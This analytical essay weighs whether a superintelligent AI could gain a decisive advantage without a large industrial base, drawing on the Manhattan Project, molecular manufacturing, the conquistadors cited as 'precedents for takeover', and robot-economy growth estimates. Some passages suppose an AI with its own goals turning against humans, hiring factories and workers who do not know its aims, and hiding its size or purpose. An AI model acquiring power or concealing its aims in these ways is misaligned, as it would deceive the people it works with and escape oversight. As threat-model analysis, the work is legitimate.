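Yudkowsky also thought that equipment could make up for missing knowledge, because the better the computers, the less researchers need to understand to build an AI. He called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers were what made AI possible. AI developers have since relied heavily on large computers, which is compatible with the trade-off he described because he expected better hardware to make brute force easier.

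### Cheaper processes

The best precedent for a cheaper process is the gas centrifuge, which eventually made enrichment plants far smaller and cheaper than K-25. But scientists already had the idea in 1940 and still needed years of experiments, and the later programmes could draw on precision industry that did not exist during the war. The centrifuge is therefore evidence that much cheaper processes exist, but not that an AI could find them by thought alone.

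Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper would still spend an hour in the shop, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and an AI thinks *s* times faster, then

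speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people would make a project almost ten times as fast if thinking accounts for 90% of the project's time, but only 1.4 times as fast if thinking accounts for 30%. Hanford was probably closer to the second case, because much of its 23 months went into construction.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever AI would also reduce the time it spends waiting. It could extract more from old data, find faster tests, run many of them in parallel or build better instruments. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, savings of only 13% and 10%. The researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, after their methods had improved, so the work sped up by much more than 13%. But the better methods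 came only after about a decade of work.

An AI could also skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Engineers did this on the GPS satellites, which carried one clock that used Einstein's theory of relativity and another that didn't. The Manhattan Project similarly paid for three enrichment plants as well as Hanford's reactors. This approach saves time by using more industry, so it is little help to someone trying to do without an industrial base.

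Einstein is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They point out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the solar eclipse of 1919, so a careful reader could have accepted it without waiting for the test. Some engineering questions can also be settled with existing evidence, and a superintelligence might answer many of them from published data.

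But relativity is a compact theory, while a factory can fail for many unrelated reasons. The first racetrack at Y-12 broke down because of leaking tanks, bad welds, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil. A better designer would have prevented some of these faults. Ruling out all of them at the design stage would also have required knowing the condition of the pipes and the quality of each weld, and physics journals don't report those details.

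### Drexler's case for molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by moving atoms or molecules to chosen positions, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes substances and relies on random collisions. Eric Drexler made the classic case for molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992). He studied mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny tool holds a reactive molecule against a particular spot until it bonds there. A factory full of such tools could in principle make another factory.

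Much of the case rests on biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that these examples show such machines are possible, and that engineers should be able to improve on them.

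Evolution can reach only designs whose intermediate steps are also useful, while an engineer can change many parts at once. The forces that fold proteins into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so there is room for much stronger machines. Drexler tried to keep his calculations conservative. For example, he studied computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than very small electronic ones.

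The supplement says that factories of the kind Drexler described could double in number every hour. At that rate, growth from a billionth of a gram to a million tonnes would take 70 doublings, or about three days, and the size of the first laboratory would hardly matter. Yudkowsky's protein scenario also depends on this kind of growth, because the amounts delivered by courier would be far too small to affect the world directly.

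The calculation assumes the machines never run short of energy or raw materials. Algae also double quickly, but they run out of light and nutrients long before they cover the planet. A factory that copied itself would also need to collect materials, remove waste heat and correct errors as it grew.

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide could store all the information in the world's books, at 100 atoms per bit. The supplement treats this as a successful use of physics to predict a technology. Even now, the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is larger than his cube and holds only a fifty-seventh as much. Getting that close took more than sixty years and an enormous chip industry, so his calculation is good evidence of what is possible but not of how cheaply anyone can build it.

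### What laboratories have achieved

The most detailed sceptical account is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. It follows the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to turn Drexler's idea into a machine. The group planned to build first with diamond-like carbon, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. The group expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

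Nearly all its published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. The atoms bonded easily to the surface but also stayed bonded to the tool, which tended to pull them off as it withdrew. Placement failed in four of five simulations with a germanium tip and in every simulation with a silicon tip. A later paper reported reliable results for germanium, which titotal found surprising. The tools could also fuse with one another, a serious problem for a factory that needs to run huge numbers of them side by side.

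Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that in ten months the team got only a few poor images of the diamond surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether an atom had gone where it should. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and made a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip by mechanical force.

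Moriarty added that scientists had been moving single atoms across surfaces for 33 years but had yet to build even a simple three-dimensional structure this way. Titotal guessed that a Drexler-style factory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

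*Grey goo is unlikely* objects on chemical grounds that a tool has to surround atoms and guide them from several sides to make them react in exactly the right way, so it must be "something very much like an enzyme". If this is correct, the first molecular factories would look more like biology than shrunken machinery. They might still begin in a small laboratory, but their builders would need tacit knowledge, a requirement that has also held back biological weapons programmes.

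None of this shows what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raised this point in a reply to the essay, asking whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He put the chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" at about 50%, and of one made of diamond-like material at about 5%. He thought experimental data or computing power would be the limit, because a million superintelligences would have plenty of ideas.

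The two agreed on more than their tone suggested. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, but had no idea how impressive it could be. They disagreed mainly about how long the experiments would take. titotal argued that people in a laboratory work at human speed, and that a fully automated laboratory would take people years to build. Kokotajlo thought a specialised automated one might take less than a year and would take at most a few, but he assumed a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants".

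That assumption greatly weakens the claim about small laboratories. An AI that could use a nation's workers, suppliers and power stations would have an industrial base, even if the machine it built fitted on a bench. His estimate is therefore compatible with the view that a decisive technology needs a lot of existing industry at the start. He also said that building the machine in secret would probably be much harder.

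Readers of the essay's LessWrong copy, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, disagreed about how much the failure of one route mattered. Some thought it barely mattered, since Yudkowsky had offered the route only as an example and a superintelligence would find another. Others replied that if people choose an example because it is the clearest route, its failure should reduce confidence at least a little. The second view is more reasonable. Diamond is one of very many materials, but supporters of the idea had studied it for years and chosen it because it looked promising.

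### Small contributions and slow adoption

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he argued that innovation comes mostly from many small contributions across the economy rather than a few great insights. On this view, most knowledge of how to make things is spread among thousands of firms. The Manhattan Project fits this description well, because DuPont's experience with continuous chemical production was as useful at Hanford as any single discovery in physics.

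An AI might make the small contributions by running many copies of itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This would work for improvements that can be found by calculation or simulation. But many industrial improvements come from operating a machine and seeing what goes wrong, so the copies would need machines to operate. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for manufacturing and weakest for software.

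In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people must turn new methods into useful products and organisations must then learn to use them. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors mainly because of the tools and institutions they have built up, not because their brains are better.

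Slow adoption is less of an obstacle for a weapon than for a consumer product. General Groves did not have to persuade millions of customers to change their habits, and a secret AI project would not either. But a weapon must still work in the real world, and its makers can't find out whether it does from a model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power also applies to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI starts with very little power and has to use other people's laboratories.

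### Whether famous projects exaggerate the minimum

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous partly because they were so large. A sample of famous projects will therefore include too many big ones, and its average will exaggerate what a decisive technology needs. Each project's cost is also only an upper limit on what it had to cost. The United States was rich and in a hurry, so it paid for speed and for several approaches at once.

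The objection is correct, and we can address it by looking at the cheapest successes. South Africa's nuclear programme cost about $250 million, compared with $1.89 billion in 1940s money for the Manhattan Project. But South Africa was repeating what other countries had already done, and stronger states could offset any advantage its bombs gave it. So although its programme is evidence of how little a bomb can cost, we can't infer from it how little a decisive technology can cost.

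Selection bias can also make small projects look more successful than they are. A failed effort by a few people usually leaves little trace, while inspectors and historians study a failure on the scale of Iraq's. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons program became well known only because the sect later attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. Anyone who looked only at the successes would overestimate a small group's chances.

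A technology that is cheap for its inventor is often cheap for rivals too, and it stops being decisive once they learn that it works and copy it. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years partly because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors. A large industrial requirement can therefore protect a lead, which would make big projects more common among decisive technologies even if historians had no preference for big projects.

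A small project could avoid this problem by acting before anyone copied it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a lead of only months might be enough for an AI with self-replicating factories. But such a technology would have to spread very quickly as well as be cheap to start.

History contains too few decisive technologies, large or small, to settle the question. Even the atomic bomb gave the United States only a temporary advantage over the Soviet Union. A single clear case of a small decisive effort would refute the claim that all such efforts must be large. Codebreaking and the Spanish conquests are two of the better candidates.

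### Wartime codebreaking

Small groups have rarely produced knowledge of as much military value as the Polish work on the German army's Enigma cipher machine. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the machine's wiring, with help from documents a German had sold to French intelligence. He and two colleagues went on to read many German messages. Poland gave its results to Britain and France in July 1939, just before the war.

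Reading the traffic throughout the war took far more people, though the effort was still small compared with the Manhattan Project. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, employed about 9,000 people by early 1945, or about 7% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. It also relied on radio stations to intercept the messages and on a factory that built some 200 electromechanical machines called bombes to search for each day's settings.

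Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, believed that codebreaking there shortened the war by at least two years, though historians dispute the length. The Allies still needed ships and aircraft to act on what they learned. Codebreaking made existing forces much more effective, so its effect depended on the industry that had equipped them.

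Britain's codebreaking advantage was also easy to offset. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read most of that traffic until December. Germany made the change without knowing that Britain had broken the cipher, and could have taken much stronger measures if it had known. Codebreaking shows how much a small group's knowledge can achieve, but it was not a decisive technology, because the advantage would last only while the enemy failed to notice it.

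### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that small groups with modest advantages in technology and experience have conquered very large populations. His three cases involve hardly any invention. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. An AI might likewise need only a moderate lead.

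The usual objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox killed many of the defenders of the Aztec capital, and an epidemic had probably helped cause the civil war that divided the Incas. Kokotajlo includes Afonso partly to meet this objection, since the Portuguese had no such advantage in Asia. But Portugal's gains there were much narrower. It held ports and taxed shipping, while large states on land remained independent.

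Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Spaniards were only a small part of the army that took the city. This fits Kokotajlo's argument to some extent, since an AI could recruit people too. But besides his 500 men and their superior knowledge, Cortés relied on the soldiers, food and porters of another Mexican state.

The Spanish and Portuguese expeditions also got their equipment from an industrial base. Spanish workshops made the steel weapons, Portuguese shipyards built ships that could carry cannon across oceans, and both countries could send reinforcements. The cost of an expedition included none of this, just as the cost of the bomb did not include the TVA's dams.

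Kokotajlo's examples are a selection of famous successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons. He found no powerful allies, lost contact with his ships and died trying to reach Mexico by sea. Only four members of the landing party are known to have survived.

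## Could an AI borrow or build the industrial base?

An AI without factories of its own could hire or direct existing ones, as the Manhattan Project did, or use them to make robots that then build new factories without human labour. In both proposals, a decisive technology still needs an industrial base, and success depends on how quickly existing industry can change what it makes.

### Borrowing existing factories

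In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, superintelligent AIs build a robot economy that at first depends on goods from human factories and ore from human mines. The forecast assumes that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than people, which it calls a reasonable but very uncertain guess. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an AI with goals of its own could turn against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

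Industry has changed direction quickly before. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared growth in output before and after sudden jumps in demand. In the table, 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
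| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Even with government money and wartime urgency, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Converting an existing plant is faster. Ford changed a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China, but usually takes two years or more in the West.

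Money is probably the easiest thing for anyone borrowing an industrial base to find, since Anthropic alone has enough on hand for a very large project. But money does not always secure delivery. Even the Manhattan Project needed the government's authority as well as cash to get some of its orders scheduled.

An AI without a government's help would have no such authority and would have to outbid other customers for scarce goods. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, American officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize rivals' data centres and give them to the leading developer, which would raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 20% to 50%.

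Workers would not have to share the AI's aims, or even know them. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the board that controlled American production, and suppliers still filled its orders. An experienced company also brings tacit knowledge, as DuPont did at Hanford. But people can leave, strike or talk, and all three happened on the Manhattan Project.

A large project can hide its purpose more easily than its size. Germany and Japan both misjudged the American bomb effort, but outsiders now track the power capacity of individual data centres. In *AI 2027*, the US government asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Israel carried out a similar attack in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor. An AI that borrowed many small services through ordinary contracts would attract less attention, but it would also gain less industrial capacity.

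### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how an AI could go on to build its own industrial base. They call it a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions. In their account, growth passes through three stages: AI-directed human labour, robot factories and nanotechnology.

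At first, AI would direct human workers, watching them through phone cameras and microphones and advising each one in real time. It could also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that moving office workers to manual jobs could double it again. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round down to ten times today's physical output.

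That is probably too high. In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the researcher Damon Binder cites data showing that a plant in the top tenth of its industry produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. If better organisation added 50% instead of tripling output, the total increase would be sixfold. Even that would require far more electricity, steel and machinery, which advice to workers cannot supply by itself.

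Robots then replace the human workers. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, a network of factories would make the parts for more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time by dividing the value of American manufacturers' physical capital by what they produce in a year:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

They think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. The ratio is crude because it counts food and medicines as if they could become factory equipment.

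Their other estimate, which they trust less, is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and building them quickly costs more, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. Their main text uses that figure, but their appendix also gives "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

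*AI 2027* compares a factory's output with the factory itself by weight instead of money. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If the factory weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it would weigh roughly 600,000 tons and produce its own weight in cars every five months. But cars cannot be used to make more cars, and the comparison omits the steelworks and parts makers that supply the factory.

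Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as experience makes robots cheaper. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year. The first three would take three years, the next three half as long, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 5.6 years.

By then there would be about 4,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every three weeks. The same change would take over nine years with five doublings per step, and less than two years with one. This arithmetic does not account for shortages of energy and materials, and a single type of machine that did not get cheaper could slow everything else.

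In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of these machines could double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals show that fast copying is possible, but the machines would need something like molecular manufacturing, which laboratories have not achieved.

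### Binder's input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed estimate from official data on 402 American industries. He assumes that AI can do all human work, including operating robots, at a competitive cost, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That success supports using the tables for planning, although the forecast involved nothing like the growth Binder describes.

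An invented economy with one product shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of goods, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of equipment in place. If nobody consumes anything, 45 cents is left for new equipment, so

growth rate = (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60 a year,

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.2 years.

With many industries, the purchases, wear and equipment become tables of numbers, *A*, *D* and *K*. The calculation looks for the mix of industries *v* that can keep growing at the highest common rate *g*:

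(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gKv*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and because more factories would be useless without more workers. If robots could staff the new factories, owners would have a reason to reinvest far more.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models 398 sectors and adds costs and delays one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes the costs and delays from the rows above it.

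| What the estimate includes | Plants at today's hours | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

A doubling time of about a year therefore requires plants to run day and night and owners to reinvest nearly everything. Robot costs also affect the result more than Binder suggests. In his series, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although he writes that even a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly.

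Energy could slow growth too. According to the series, the economy would use up most of the world's oil by the time it had grown about fourfold. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, not counting construction delays. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed.

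Better production methods could have the opposite effect. In a later part of the series, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories drop offices and other things that only people need, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. Construction delays would matter much more at that speed, because building a factory for half a year could take up a whole doubling time.

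### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy makes too few of the goods that rapid growth would require. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this change would take. It uses electricity and other utilities to represent the whole economy, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. If plants kept today's hours, utilities would double in 4.3 years and again in another 1.9 years. Running plants day and night would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back to about four years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save at most a few months, since most are housing or still in use.

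The series also gives a simpler calculation in which investors put a share *s* of GDP into a fully automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests all it makes. If *k* is the ratio of capital to yearly output, the economy doubles after

*t* = ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*.

Binder finds that investing 13% of GDP a year would double total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% would double it in about twelve. For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $32 billion a year, which a single large AI company could raise. But the formula assumes that an automated sector can start at any size. In practice it would need hundreds of industries from the start, and nobody can build a chip factory or steelworks at a thousandth of its normal size. A small investor would have to keep buying from the human economy until its own sector was large enough to replace those suppliers.

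Doubling the supply of energy takes over two years even in Binder's faster case. A superintelligence that appeared after a fast takeoff of days, weeks or months would therefore have to start with roughly the industrial base that existed beforehand, unless it found a much faster way to build.

### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière start from actual robots and their parts. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a more established product, but production of these was doubling only every eight years.

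The main shortage would be precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak motion into the slow, strong motion of a joint. A typical humanoid has between 20 and 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million reducers a year of one important type, and each robot in the study needs six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 robots a year.

Another type of reducer limits the number of robots to the same level. Reaching that limit would take every reducer of this type in the world, including those that other industries now buy. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, although robots in warehouses and light industry may not need such hands.

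Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière consider a hypothetical jump in demand at the end of 2027, caused by robots becoming able to do most manual work. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if gear production grew very quickly. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

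Making 10 million a year would take about 20 very large factories, with about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operators. That workforce, not counting the factories' suppliers, is close to the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

A single weapons project could use far fewer robots. In Binder's model, one robot working day and night replaces about four full-time workers, so about 31,000 robots could replace the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000 if they were able to do every job. Manufacturers made about half as many humanoid robots in 2025, but today's models can do little useful work. The project would also still need its suppliers' miners, machinists and power-station crews.

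### What separates the two estimates

| | Binder | Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the work | AI | People |
| Robots building robots | Included | Mostly set aside |
| Parts and suppliers | Averaged over broad industries | Examined one by one |
| Period | Roughly a decade | Three years after demand jumps |
| What grows | All physical output | Production of particular robots |

These assumptions matter more after the first few years, because robots cannot speed up production much until there are a lot of them. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would eventually shorten their timetable. Binder calls the two robot forecasts "broadly comparable", since his model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. But he is using their range of 5 to 15 million a year, which is three to five times what they call clearly achievable.

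Binder's use of broad industries is harder to defend for the early years. To model the change from today's economy, he groups all production into 71 sectors. Such a model can show plenty of machinery overall even when a shortage of one kind of gear is holding up factories. It also assumes a country can expand all production at home, although the United States now imports many of its most advanced chips.

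Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem with chips. One thought production of the most advanced chips might become the main obstacle by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so builders could spend much more on them. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his model might hide a chip shortage within a larger sector. His answer is weakest when extra money cannot buy faster delivery, as AI companies have found with data-centre equipment.

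Another reader asked who would buy all this output. One commenter replied that countries could use it in an arms race, which has no natural limit. This answer works better for a government seeking a military advantage than for ordinary companies, which need customers.

Binder also considers what happens if AI cannot automate everything. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. This assumes they could learn the new work. The Manhattan Project could not find enough electricians even with first claim on them, and retraining millions of office workers would take time.

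*Comment on Barnett 2025* makes a related criticism of a different forecast. It warns that a model based on small past changes in the workforce may miss the bottlenecks that would appear if AI multiplied the number of workers a thousandfold. Binder's main estimate partly avoids this problem because it keeps each industry's methods fixed. The problem affects his estimate of four to eight months more, because that estimate depends partly on how far industries could replace machines with very cheap labour.

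### What a two-year lead would be worth

If two countries start with equal industries, both double their output every year, and one begins two years earlier, the leader's output will be

2 × 2 = 4 times

its rival's. More generally, the ratio is 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, the estimate that allows for consumption, a two-year lead is worth a factor of only 1.9. During a first doubling that takes four years, it is worth about 1.4 at most.

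The follower may also start with more industry. *Situational Awareness* notes that China built roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If the follower began with twice the leader's industry, a fourfold advantage for the leader would shrink to twofold. A country could also catch up by consuming less. In Binder's example, two countries start equal, and after two years the one that reinvests everything has twice the output of the one that reinvests half. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one.

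They also discuss whether twice a rival's GDP could give a country a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Four times the output would not protect a country from a nuclear-armed rival unless it could also stop the rival's missiles.

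A rival would have time to respond, because factories and power stations take months or years to build and are hard to hide. In one branch of the fictional scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States and China sabotage each other for about a year. The conflict grows into a war fought with drones and robots, and China wins because its industry has expanded faster.
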